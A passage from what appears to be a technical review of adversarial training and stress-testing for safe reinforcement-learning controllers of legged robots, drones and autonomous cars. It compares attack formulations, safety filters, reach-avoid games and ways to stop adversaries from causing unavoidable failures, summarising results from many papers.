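Liu and colleagues' adversaries can reverse an error from one step to the next, unlike the adversary that Shi and colleagues used on the stronger ANYmal controller. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers errors that change more slowly, such as a warehouse robot's indoor positioning signal drifting steadily to one side until the robot enters a hazardous area.

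They model this with a temporally coupled attack, in which the error $p_t$ at one step has to stay close to the error at the step before:

$$\|p_t - p_{t-1}\| \le \bar\epsilon_t, \qquad \bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha\,\|p_{t-1}\|.$$

The allowed change $\bar\epsilon_t$ can only grow, so the restriction may hardly matter late in an episode. The adversary minimises predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times predicted cost. Because $\lambda$ is below 1, removing a unit of reward lowers this objective more than adding a unit of cost.

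The *TCRL* defence trains the controller without an adversary. It calculates which actions the controller could take for any false observation within the range, then trains a critic to predict the cost if the controller took the worst of these actions at every step. The controller must keep this predicted cost below the threshold. Two further constraints make the sequence of rewards harder for an adversary to predict. The critic's definition takes the maximum over possible actions, but the published training loss takes the minimum. If the code also takes the minimum, the critic predicts the cost under the mildest attack instead of the worst.

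Xu and colleagues tested a ball and a car on the same two kinds of task, with ten random seeds. Each cell gives the cost first under the gradual attack, then under Liu and colleagues' cost-maximising attack.

| Task | No defence | Trained against cost-maximising adversary | *TCRL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 / 76.4 | 25.3 / 8.6 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5 / 10.6 | 29.3 / 4.6 | 1.6 / 6.6 |
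| Car-Circle | 2.7 / 25.6 | 2.8 / 2.7 | 2.4 / 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 30.8 / 282 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.7 |

*TCRL* had the lowest cost under the gradual attack in every task, by a large margin for the ball and a small one for the car. Under the cost-maximising attack, training against the cost-maximising adversary gave a lower cost than *TCRL* in every task. Xu and colleagues report reductions of up to 190 times, but that is relative to a controller trained on random errors in Car-Run. *TCRL*'s cost was about half that of the adversarially trained car.

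The ball results are further evidence that the cost-maximising adversary misses harmful attacks. Xu and colleagues say that all their attacks share the same limit on error size, so a true cost-maximiser would have found the gradual attacks that raised the hardened ball's cost to 25 and 29.

### Attacks learned from safe behavior

All these adversaries use critics trained on the reward or cost the engineer defined. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that an adversary can cause violations without access to the cost or the controller's internals. Their adversary starts with 20 recorded episodes of safe driving or flying.

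The adversary learns three models from these recordings and its own practice in the same environment. The first scores how much a state looks like the practice runs rather than the safe recordings, the second stands in for the controller, and the third predicts the next observation. The adversary then searches for a false observation that would lead the stand-in into a high-scoring state, and gives that observation to the real controller.

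The score separates the recordings from the practice runs, which isn't the same as separating safe states from unsafe ones, but it still helped the attack. In a test that used the real controller's gradients, the attack raised the cost in Car-Circle to 100.7, compared with 52.8 when Fan and colleagues shuffled the labels used to train the score and 39.1 with random errors.

The full attack caused more violations than random errors in 12 of 15 cases (five environments, each with three perturbation ranges). In seven, it also beat both of Liu and colleagues' attacks, which had access to the critics. In Drone-Run, widening the perturbation range raised the cost from 9 to 256 while the reward rose from 829 to 964, so an operator watching only the reward would have seen an improvement.

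Total cost can also understate harm. In Drone-Circle, a wider range raised the share of steps with violations from 9% to 26%, but it also raised the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%. Shorter episodes leave less time for violations, so the total cost eventually fell. A cost-maximising adversary may therefore keep a drone flying outside its safe zone rather than crash it, for the same reason that a reward-minimising adversary may keep a walking robot on its feet.

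Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track by altering the encoded camera image and the speed readings. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under this attack, but stayed on it with random errors or no attack. Its reward stopped rising at the speed limit, so it gained nothing directly by speeding, yet it was still vulnerable to an adversary that searched for unsafe states.

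They then tried the attack on Liu and colleagues' hardened controllers, with these costs:

| Defence | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained on random errors | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Trained against cost-maximising adversary | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Trained against reward-maximising adversary | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Penalty for changed actions, action-changing attack | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
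| Penalty for changed actions, cost-maximising attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training helped moderately in Car-Circle and inconsistently in Drone-Circle, and appears to have made results worse in Drone-Run. The penalty for changed actions worked better in all three tasks, though it again reduced reward somewhat.

The test allowed errors of up to 0.10, but Liu and colleagues report training the cars with errors of only up to 0.05 and the drones with up to 0.025. The results therefore don't contradict the guarantee, which covers only the range used in training. Fan and colleagues also tested only one controller for each defence and task.

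The undefended figure for Drone-Run is also misleadingly low, because the attack worked poorly on that controller. In a separate test, random errors of the same size raised the controller's cost to 128.8. Compared with that figure, training against the cost-maximising adversary didn't make the drone less safe, although training against the reward-maximising one may have.

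## What should the controller optimise while the adversary seeks failures?

The controller's objective is a separate choice from the adversary's. Shi and colleagues kept ANYmal's original task reward, while Liu and colleagues set a cost limit for their cars and drones. Other researchers trained a controller for safety alone, taught it to act unlike the adversary, or combined task and safety in one value. In the table, $J$ is the discounted task reward and $J_C$ is the discounted cost.

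| Approach | Controller maximises | Adversary maximises | Zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the task reward | $J$ | $J_C$ | no |
| Limit the cost | $J-\lambda(J_C-d)$ | $J_C$ | no |
| Safety alone | the worst safety margin | the negative of that margin | yes |
| Act unlike the adversary | difference from the adversary's behavior, with low predicted cost | $J_C$ | no |
| Combine task and safety | a task value capped by a safety value | the negative of that value | yes |

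### The price of a fall

If the controller keeps optimising its task reward, a fall lowers its return only by the future reward it loses. If that future reward is worth 150, at 1.5 per step, raising the chance of an immediate fall by one percentage point lowers the expected return by 1.5, the same as losing one step of good walking. An engineer who considers falls worse than that has to penalise them more heavily.

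With a cost limit, the engineer only has to choose the threshold $d$. Training adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$, which weights cost against reward, raising it while the cost is above $d$ and lowering it when the cost is below. Suppose a fast gait earns 100 and falls in 10% of episodes, a careful gait earns 90 and falls in 2%, and the limit is 2%. The fast gait exceeds the limit by 0.08, so at $\lambda=100$ it scores $100-100\times0.08=92$, while the careful gait scores 90. Above $\lambda=125$, the careful gait scores higher.

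The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the adversary. A stronger adversary causes more falls, which raises $\lambda$ and makes the controller more cautious, so the adversary then has to find new attacks. An engineer could make this game zero-sum by having the adversary minimise $J-\lambda J_C$ instead. That adversary would mostly try to lower the task reward when $\lambda$ is small and to cause falls when $\lambda$ is large, so its target would shift during training.

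### A game over the safety margin

If the controller optimises safety alone, the game is zero-sum again, because the controller tries to raise the worst safety margin and the adversary tries to lower it. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses such a game for two four-legged robots, with an adversary that can apply up to 50 N anywhere on the torso. Its failure margin $g(x)$ is the smaller of two values, the height of the lowest torso corner minus 10 cm and the height of the lowest knee minus 5 cm.

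A robot that stays up for three seconds may already be toppling when the time runs out. Nguyen and colleagues therefore require it to get, without failing, into a low, steady stance on all four feet that a simple controller can then hold. A game with this goal is called a reach-avoid game. A second margin, $\ell(x)$, is zero or more when the robot is in the stance.

The value of the game with $H$ steps follows from working backwards:

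$$V_H(x)=\min\{\ell(x),g(x)\},$$

$$V_k(x)=\max_u\min_d\,\min\bigl\{g(x),\,\max\{\ell(x),V_{k+1}(x')\}\bigr\}.$$

Here $u$ is the controller's action, $d$ the adversary's disturbance and $x'$ the resulting state. The inner maximum gives the robot credit for reaching the stance now or later, and the minimum with $g(x)$ prevents a later recovery from cancelling an earlier fall.

For example, suppose $g$ is 12, 4, 6 and 9 over four steps, while $\ell$ is −5, −8, −2 and 3. Every step then has a value of 3, so the robot wins. If the torso had dipped too low at the second step, with $g$ at −1, the first two steps would both have a value of −1, even though the robot still reached the stance.

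A robot's state has too many dimensions to compute these values exactly, so Nguyen and colleagues train one neural network, the critic, to estimate them. The controller learns actions that raise the critic's estimate, and the adversary learns disturbances that lower it. The researchers recommend updating the controller less often than the adversary and keeping a leaderboard of the best earlier versions of each, so that neither adapts only to its latest opponent.

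### Simulating the worst case before acting

Training a controller only for safety does not reward it for walking anywhere. In pulling tests on a Ghost Robotics S40 quadruped, the simple controller that holds the stance withstood 140 to 174 N, depending on the direction. The learned safety controller withstood 101 to 150 N, and a version trained by domain randomisation, with no adversary, withstood only 43 to 72 N.

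Nguyen and colleagues use the safety controller to filter the actions of an ordinary walking controller. When the walking controller proposes an action, a simulator runs that action and then the safety controller for up to three seconds, while the learned adversary pushes the simulated robot. If the simulated robot reaches the stance without failing, the real robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the safety controller takes over.

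If the simulator is accurate, a simulated fall is strong evidence of danger because it identifies a specific disturbance that would topple the robot. A simulated success is weaker evidence of safety, since a better adversary might have found a disturbance that would make it fall.

On the S40, the researchers compared this gameplay filter with a simpler one that uses the critic to check whether an action is safe, without simulating anything. They pulled the robot with a rope in one test and had it cross a slope and foam mounds in another.

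| Controller | Pulling: runs without a fall | Pulls withstood | Pulls withstood, up to about 55 N | Terrain: runs without a fall | Time to cross terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking controller alone | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 16 s |
| With critic filter | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 10 | 34 s |
| With gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 33 of 35 | 10 of 10 | 41 s |

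All three falls with the gameplay filter came at peak forces above the 50 N used in training. The terrain result may be more impressive, since the filter had trained only on flat ground. However, the pulls varied from run to run, and the handmade walking controller was a weak baseline. On a Unitree Go2, the gameplay filter prevented a fall in 8 of 10 pulling runs, against 7 of 10 for the manufacturer's walking controller. That difference is too small to show which is better.

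In simulation, a filter that required the robot to reach the stance had no failures even when it looked only 0.1 seconds ahead, though it intervened more often. A filter that checked only for failure within a short lookahead did worse than no filter, because it missed falls that came slightly later.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a new adversary against each finished controller and ran 1,000 simulated games per pairing. The table shows the share of games without a failure.

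| Controller | Its own fresh adversary | Adversary trained against the gameplay filter | Random forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking controller alone | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Safety controller alone | 37% | 17% | 88% |
| With critic filter | 44% | 10% | 86% |
| With gameplay filter | 3% | 3% | 84% |

The gameplay filter almost always failed under this re-attack, although the forces were no larger than those used in its training. Random forces also caused failures in 16% of games, so some starting positions may have been impossible to recover from, but such positions can't explain the whole drop.

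The critic filter looks strong in the first column because the adversary trained against it was weak. An adversary trained against a different controller cut the filter's score from 44% to 10%. A re-attack score is therefore only an upper limit on a controller's worst-case performance. Nguyen and colleagues warn against relying on the filter alone in a system where failure would be catastrophic.

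### Training the task controller with its filter

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the walking controller should be trained with its filter or have the filter added only after training. Their Go2 robots played a touchdown game on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

They first trained a safety controller against an opponent that tried to make it fail, then built a filter from the controller. They then trained the players with the filter in place, so each player learned what happened when the filter changed its actions. At this stage the opponent played to win, and causing a failure was only one way to win.

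The baselines learned to play the game and to stay safe at the same time, using several of the controller objectives above. Each table cell gives the win rate, followed by the share of games without a safety violation.

| Training method | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter added later | Symmetric game, no filter | Symmetric game, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
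| Task reward, episode ends at a violation | 68% / 70% | 46% / 69% | 56% / 84% | 51% / 88% |
| Penalty for violations | 51% / 69% | 42% / 77% | 53% / 76% | 54% / 89% |
| Cost limit, enforced at each update | 22% / 47% | 31% / 71% | 38% / 65% | 41% / 84% |
| Cost limit, adjustable price | 63% / 68% | 50% / 76% | 37% / 69% | 45% / 92% |

Players that trained with the filter won 78% of the attack-and-defence games and 77% of the symmetric ones, and avoided violations in 88% and 90% respectively. Adding the filter after training usually improved safety, but in the attack-and-defence game it lowered the win rate of three of the four baselines by 10 to 22 points. Those players kept proposing actions that the filter overrode.

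The comparison on real robots is smaller. Against a human, the robot trained with the filter scored in 7 of 10 attacks and stopped the human in 7 of 10 defences. The best baseline, which had no filter, scored in 5 attacks and stopped the human in 6 defences. With so few trials, the difference could easily be chance. One cost-limited robot had no violations while defending, but it never stopped the human because it wandered across the field.

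Wu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter needn't make a player easier to beat if both players commit to safe moves. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one, so any safe strategy that works without the filter also works with it. Violations occurred in about a tenth of the games, so their learned filter isn't perfect.

### Acting unlike the adversary

*Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) presents AdvEx-RL, in which the adversary controls the robot itself rather than pushing it or falsifying its sensors. The adversary learns to cause as many safety violations as possible. A separate safety policy then learns to act as differently from the adversary as it can, and a shield switches to this policy when the task policy proposes a dangerous action.

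The method measures difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the safety policy often picks actions that the adversary almost never would:

$$D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{safe}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{adv}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{safe}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{adv}}(a|s)}\right].$$

An action that differs from the adversary's can still be unsafe. Suppose a robot faces a cliff, with a wall on its left and open floor on its right, and the adversary drives forward 98% of the time and turns left or right 1% each. Always turning left and always turning right both have a divergence of $\log 100$, about 4.6, from the adversary's policy, but turning left hits the wall. Rahman and colleagues therefore also train the safety policy to choose actions with a low predicted cost.

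The proof assumes that the adversary is optimal and that every state has at least one safe action. The second assumption fails when a walking robot has tipped too far to recover.

The shield relies on the adversary's critic, which predicts the cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then behaves as badly as possible. A robot near a wall can therefore look unsafe even if it could easily turn away. The gameplay filter more usefully checks whether the robot would fail if it tried its best to recover. Rahman and colleagues have to tune the shield's threshold for each environment.

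The AdvEx-RL experiments compared the method with seven baselines on simulated navigation tasks, not legged robots. With random or adversarial changes to the robot's actions, AdvEx-RL's safety score stayed above 75%, higher than any baseline's. But the score is the share of the maximum episode length that passes before the first violation, so a robot could score 75% even if it crashed in every episode.

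Switching between two policies can also trap a robot in a loop, if the safety policy moves it away from danger and the task policy sends it back. Rahman and colleagues looked for such loops in 100,000 test episodes and found none. They didn't include a baseline trained against an adversary, so their results can't show how much of the benefit comes from training against an adversary and how much comes from acting differently from it.

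### One value for task and safety

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine task and safety in one value function, with no separate filter. In simplified notation, the value of an action under a given disturbance is

$$Q=(1-\gamma)\min\{r,g\}+\gamma\min\bigl\{r+\mathbb{E}[V(s')],\;Q_{\text{safe}}\bigr\}.$$

$Q_{\text{safe}}$ estimates the worst margin if the current controller keeps running under attack. Once the task value exceeds $Q_{\text{safe}}$, further task reward no longer helps. The controller maximises $Q$ and the adversary minimises it, so the adversary can lower $Q$ by disrupting the task or by threatening safety.

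To keep the cap from limiting a safe robot's reward, Rao and colleagues multiply the safety margin by a constant $K$. If $K$ is large enough, the adversary in effect minimises task reward for as long as the controller takes only actions that keep it safe. A sufficient value is

$$K=\frac{(2-\gamma)R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\delta$ the smallest safety value that any of the safe controllers can have. With $\gamma=0.99$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, this gives $K=1{,}010$. Such a large factor can make training unstable, so in practice the researchers tune it by hand.

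They tested the methods on 11 simulated tasks under adversarial disturbances, with five training runs per method and 300 test episodes per run. The table gives reward and then cost for five of the tasks.

| Task | Combined value | Safety filter | Cost limit, PPO | Cost limit, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3267 / 0.03 | 1170 / 0.00 | 1074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Walker2d | 2870 / 0.00 | 973 / 0.00 | 3963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
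| Ant, speed limit (v0) | 941 / 0.00 | 674 / 0.05 | 113 / 0.89 | 1252 / 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit (v1) | 2238 / 0.00 | 1152 / 0.00 | 2296 / 0.36 | 1687 / 0.47 |
| Walker2d, speed limit (v1) | 2057 / 0.02 | 576 / 0.21 | 1178 / 1.52 | 433 / 0.60 |

The combined method's average cost was at most 0.03 in all 11 tasks, and it had the highest reward in six. Except in the easy pendulum task, every method that earned more reward also had a higher cost. The safety filter was often just as safe but usually earned far less reward.

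### What a non-zero-sum game gives up

In the kind of zero-sum game Wu and colleagues study, the best result the controller can guarantee equals the worst result the adversary can force. This shared number, called the value of the game, gives training a definite target, but non-zero-sum games generally have no such number.

Suppose an adversary can either trip a robot, leaving it with a reward of 60 and a 30% chance of falling, or drag on it, leaving it with a reward of 20 and a 5% chance of falling. An adversary that seeks failures will trip it. The controller then earns 60, although its worst-case reward is the 20 it would earn under dragging. The 30% is the highest fall rate these two attacks can cause, but only for this controller.

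Training can also go round in circles. In another invented example, each cell gives the controller's reward and the chance of a fall.

| Controller | Adversary pushes | Adversary makes the floor slippery |
|---|---|---|
| Long strides | 80 / 5% | 50 / 30% |
| Short strides | 60 / 20% | 65 / 5% |

When the controller takes long strides, the adversary does best by making the floor slippery. The controller then switches to short strides, the adversary switches to pushing, and the controller goes back to long strides.

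Zero-sum games can also cycle like this, but if the number of choices is finite and each player responds to the average of the other's past behavior, those averages approach a solution. In some non-zero-sum games, even the averages keep cycling. A non-zero-sum game can also have several stable outcomes with different fall rates, so two training runs may both settle yet produce robots that aren't equally safe.

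Zero-sum training has less of an advantage with neural networks. Rao and colleagues prove convergence only for problems whose values all fit in a table, and only if learning gets close enough to a safe solution. They learn the safety value faster than the combined value because a small change in the combined value can abruptly change the controller's behavior. Nguyen and colleagues do not guarantee that their zero-sum game converges, and their re-attack shows how far from a true worst case training can end.

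Non-zero-sum training has also worked in practice, as in ANYmal's two rounds of hardening. Training against a mix of old and new opponents makes a controller less likely to exchange one weakness for another. Wu and colleagues drew an earlier version of the opponent with 35% probability.

### When the task reward is enough

When the failure is a fall, the controller can often keep optimising the task reward, provided the robot can expect enough reward after it recovers. Suppose an attack holds the reward at −0.2 a step for one second, after which the robot walks normally and earns 1.5 a step. Staying up is worth about 83 in total, so the task reward strongly favours recovery. Falling would be the better option only if the attack lasted much longer.

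An adversary that attacks only occasionally, like the one Zhang and colleagues used on their humanoid, suits a controller trained on its unchanged task reward. If the attacks are constant, the engineer may need to add a survival bonus or a fall penalty to that reward.

The task reward is a poor objective when a failure doesn't end the episode, as with an overloaded knee, and a worse one when failure increases the reward, as with speeding. Handling such failures requires a cost limit, a filter or a combined value.

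At a discount factor of 0.99, a fall five seconds away lowers the controller's discounted return by only about 12, compared with 150 for an immediate fall, so the controller may learn a gait that earns reward quickly but makes the robot fall later. The task reward also penalises a gentle fall as much as one that breaks the robot.

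## What keeps the adversary from causing failures no controller could avoid?

A controller learns little from a failure it couldn't have avoided. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.7, the feet of a 50 kg robot can resist about 340 N of sideways force. A stronger steady push will move the robot whatever the controller does. On a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.2, 100 N is enough.

A failure-seeking adversary has an incentive to use all the force it has, because extra force makes a fall more likely and isn't penalized. In an invented example of how this affects learning, the controller can respond to a push by stepping with it or by standing stiffly.

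| Adversary's force | Falls if the robot steps | Falls if it stands stiffly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 N | 0% | 1% | 1 point |
| 80 N | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| 400 N | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The controller learns by comparing the outcomes of its responses, so it learns most at 80 N. The adversary tends to choose 400 N, where both responses fail equally often. At that force, the controller might still learn to stay up a little longer, or to fall sooner if its reward under attack is negative, but it wouldn't learn to step.

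### Limits taken from real robots

The simplest remedy is to match the perturbation range to what the robot will meet in use. Shi and colleagues set these limits for attacks on the competition-winning ANYmal controller. The last column follows from their rule that no signal may change by more than a tenth of its maximum in 0.02 seconds.

| Signal | Limit | Fastest change per second |
|---|---|---|
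| Forward and sideways speed command | ±0.5 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| Turning command | ±0.5 rad/s | 2.5 rad/s |
| Error in roll, pitch or yaw | ±3° | 15° |
| Force on the feet | ±15 N | 75 N |

Every signal therefore needs at least 0.4 seconds to swing from one extreme to the other.

The orientation limit has the clearest basis, because the team measured errors of nearly that size with a motion-capture system. The team based the other limits on its experience with robots in the field. The 5-degree limit in the re-attack is based on expert judgment.

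Limiting the adversary to realistic disturbances doesn't guarantee that the controller can avoid failing, and it rules out unrealistic disturbances that could be good practice. In this case the hardened controller later withstood attacks within the same limits. That is good evidence that the original controller's falls were avoidable, but it is available only after the training has worked.

### Smoother attacks

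Shi and colleagues' smoothness penalty, described earlier, discourages the adversary from flipping between its extreme values. A controller trained against such unrealistic flips might prepare for the wrong problem. The penalty multiplies the infinity norms of the layers in the adversary's network. A layer's infinity norm is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one unit, and it limits how much the layer can amplify a change in its input. Because a change passes through the layers in turn, the product of the norms limits how much the whole network can amplify it. If three layers have norms of 4, 3 and 2, a change of 0.01 in the sensor readings can change the output by at most 0.24.

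The real change is usually much smaller than this bound, so the penalty may restrict the adversary more than necessary. The penalty limits how much the adversary's output changes for a given change in the robot's state, but not how fast that output changes over time. When a foot hits the ground, the joint speeds change suddenly, and the attack can change suddenly too.

The adversary can still push steadily at full force without being penalized, because the penalty applies to the network's weights and the push can come from its constant terms. In simulation, the smooth adversary toppled the robot, as the abrupt one did. Smoothness makes an attack more realistic, but the force must still be limited so that a controller can survive it.

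### A budget for attacks

In *Keep on Going*, Zhang and colleagues limit how often their adversary may interfere with the humanoid. At each step the adversary chooses a disturbance and a switch $b_t$, which is 1 if it attacks and 0 if it waits. It then solves

$$\max_{b,\,\pi_{adv}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat R(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t b_t\le N_a,$$

where $\hat R$ is the adversary's reward and $N_a$ is the number of steps it may attack.

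A hard limit like this is awkward to train with, so the researchers replace it with a price $\lambda$ per attack:

$$\max_{b,\,\pi_{adv}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat R(s_t,a_t)\right]-\lambda\sum_t b_t.$$

An attack is now worthwhile only if it raises the adversary's expected future reward by more than $\lambda$. Over 1,000 steps, attacking at every step incurs a total penalty of 1 at $\lambda=0.001$, 100 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 10,000 at $\lambda=10$.

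Across this range, an attack penalty of about 0.1 gave the best controller. Zhang and colleagues argue that with a lower penalty, the adversary wastes attacks when the robot is stable and pushes it into states it wouldn't normally visit. The best penalty depends on the scale of the adversary's reward, so another team can't assume 0.1 will work.

$\lambda$ takes the place of a multiplier for the limit $N_a$, but the researchers set it by hand. They don't raise it when the adversary attacks too often, so the number of attacks can vary. This may be an advantage, because the adversary attacked more often on harder tasks such as dancing than on simple walking, and a fixed number of attacks would have prevented that.

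Limiting the number of attacks wouldn't by itself prevent unavoidable falls, because one enormous shove counts as a single attack. Even with modest forces, the limit encourages the adversary to attack when one disturbance is enough to cause a fall, which may be when recovery is hardest. The adversary therefore still needs limits on the size of its disturbances, which Zhang and colleagues also set.

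### Widening the range during training

An engineer can also start with a narrow perturbation range and widen it as the controller improves, as Liu and colleagues did with false observations. Early in training, the controller may not have learned any action that withstands even a moderate attack. For example, the limit on a push could start at 20 N and rise by 5 N whenever the robot falls in fewer than a fifth of the attacked episodes.

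A curriculum of disturbances can also be used without an adversary. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) trains a quadruped this way, with disturbances from six directions. A learned policy adjusts the gait and footholds, and a conventional controller carries them out. In simulation, this robot survived 77% of the tests on average, compared with 50% for a purely model-based controller. The model-based controller had no learned part, so the comparison doesn't show how much the curriculum contributed.

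A curriculum delays unavoidable attacks but can't identify them. If progress stalls at 85 N, the robot may have reached a physical limit, or its training may be stuck.

### Making the adversary pay for force

A more flexible approach is to let the adversary use a large force but charge it for doing so. The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that measures robustness as the worst ratio of damage to disturbance:

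$$\|T\|_\infty^2=\sup_{w\neq0}\frac{\sum_k\|y_k\|^2}{\sum_k\|w_k\|^2}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the disturbance at step $k$ and $y_k$ is the error it causes. If a controller has a low value, a small disturbance never causes a large error.

The quadruped method of Long and colleagues sets an upper bound on such a ratio. Their adversary chooses a force using the robot's current state and is meant to push the robot to the "most unstable but recoverable state". Training enforces the bound by dual gradient descent, which adjusts a multiplier much as training with a cost limit does. The team tested the real robot with a hit from a 5 kg ball, a floor covered in grease and an adult dragging its leg on stairs. A bounded ratio encourages efficient attacks, but it doesn't by itself prove that the robot can recover from each one.

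Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, make the ratio itself the objective. Their adversary maximises

$$\frac{J_1}{J_2}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k\gamma^k c_k\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k\gamma^k\|w_k\|^2\right]},$$

where $c_k$ is the controller's task cost, which grows with tilt, drift and effort. The adversary gains from a stronger push only if the cost grows by a larger percentage than the squared force. A 10% stronger push raises the squared force by 21%, so it has to raise the cost by more than 21%.

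With invented numbers for a single push, the effect on falls looks like this:

| Force | Cost to the controller | Cost divided by squared force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3, robot falls | 12 | 1.33 |
| 5, robot falls | 13 | 0.52 |

An adversary that maximized cost would pick a force of 5. With the ratio, it would pick 3, the weakest push that causes a fall and the one the controller has the best chance of learning to survive.

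With the plain ratio, though, the adversary could do best by barely pushing at all. If the robot has a cost of 0.1 when nobody pushes it, a force of 0.01 gives a ratio of 1,000. In training, Lee and Lee add 1 to each term they divide by, mainly for numerical stability, which makes the objective roughly $(J_1+1)/(J_2+1)$. The push of 3 then scores 1.3 and no push scores 1.1, but a push of 1 scores only 0.75, so an adversary that improves in small steps could stay near zero force.

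Lee and Lee tested the method on pendulums balanced on a moving cart, with 20 random seeds. The table compares the method's average cost for a double pendulum under constant pushes with that of the best of six other training methods.

| Push during the test | Ratio-based adversary | Best alternative | Method of the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 | random forces |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 | random forces |
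| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 | adversary with no charge for force |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 | adversary with no charge for force |

At a push of 4, the ratio-trained controller fell in 8% of episodes. Controllers trained with the five methods in the main comparison, including the one whose adversary had no penalty for force, fell in 54% to 100%. At a push of 6, more than any adversary could use in training, the ratio-trained controller fell in 78%.

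On a single pendulum, where a fall doesn't end the episode, the method had no clear advantage. Its cost under the largest push was 34.1, compared with 28.5 for training against an adversary with no force penalty, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and Lee suggest that penalizing force helps most where an unrestrained adversary would cause falls that are hard to recover from. All these tests used constant pushes rather than a new adversary, so they don't measure the worst case. The method also offers no formal H-infinity guarantee.

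This adversary also maximises task cost rather than falls. A fall of the double pendulum adds a one-off cost of 10. At a discount factor of 0.99, holding both joints about 13 degrees out of line indefinitely would add the same total cost, so the adversary can still have an incentive to keep a robot staggering even when force is penalised. Putting the fall cost $J_C$ in the numerator would reward the adversary for falls per unit of squared force.

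### Whose fault was the crash?

Researchers who test self-driving cars have a similar problem, because a simulated pedestrian can always run into a car. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the adversary controls both the pedestrians at a crosswalk and the noise in the car's sensors. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden object in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020) that the pedestrians would be to blame for most of the collisions this adversary finds.

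Adaptive stress testing penalizes the adversary for unlikely behavior, but far less than for failing to cause a collision. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* bases the penalty for unlikely behavior on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an action is from the average, relative to how much such actions normally vary. A pedestrian who accelerates three standard deviations more than average adds a penalty of 3 per step, or 300 over 100 steps. A run that ends 2 metres short of a collision loses 120,000, so the adversary scores higher by causing almost any collision, however implausible.

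Kuutti and colleagues instead restrict the adversary to driving the lead car on a straight highway, with the car under test following it. The adversary can't interfere with the follower's sensors, brake harder than 6 m/s² or leave a set speed range. The adversary's reward rises as the follower gets closer. If the follower hits the lead car from behind, the follower is normally at fault.

A rough calculation suggests that these limits also leave room to avoid a crash. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, 60 metres apart, which is the two-second gap the follower aims for. The lead car brakes as hard as it can to 17 m/s, the lowest speed in the narrowest range. On the slipperiest simulated road, the follower can brake at about 3.9 m/s². If it reacts at once, it travels 78 metres while slowing to 17 m/s, and the lead car travels 70 metres in the same time, so the gap shrinks by only about 8 metres.

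The adversary still caused 11,227 collisions in 50,000 episodes against a controller trained by imitation. That controller kept accelerating to close a large gap even while the car ahead was braking. A controller trained by reinforcement learning had 16 collisions in another 50,000 episodes, all after Kuutti and colleagues raised the lead car's top speed from 30 to 35 m/s. Neither controller had collided in earlier tests with hand-designed manoeuvres, and the imitation controller had looked safer in those tests.

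The restrictions rule out many scenarios, including cars that cut in and pedestrians who step into the road. A controller could avoid some of the crashes in these scenarios, even when the other party is to blame. For training, whether the controller could have avoided a crash matters more than who caused it.

### Training on avoidable collisions

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to design crash tests in simulation, applies a simple rule for avoidability. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly beforehand, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or more space ahead than

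$$d_{\text{stop}}=\frac{v^2}{2\times6.5}+1.5.$$

At 15 m/s, the required distance is 18.8 metres. By this rule, about 40% of the collisions in one set of tests were avoidable. The rule can count unavoidable collisions as avoidable, because it ignores reaction time and includes clear road from before the hazard appeared. It is also meant for sorting test results, not for training a controller.

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, build avoidability into training. They argue that an unavoidable collision gives the driving controller the same large penalty whatever it does, which can teach it to drive too cautiously or make training collapse. Their generator picks a dangerous path for another vehicle by solving

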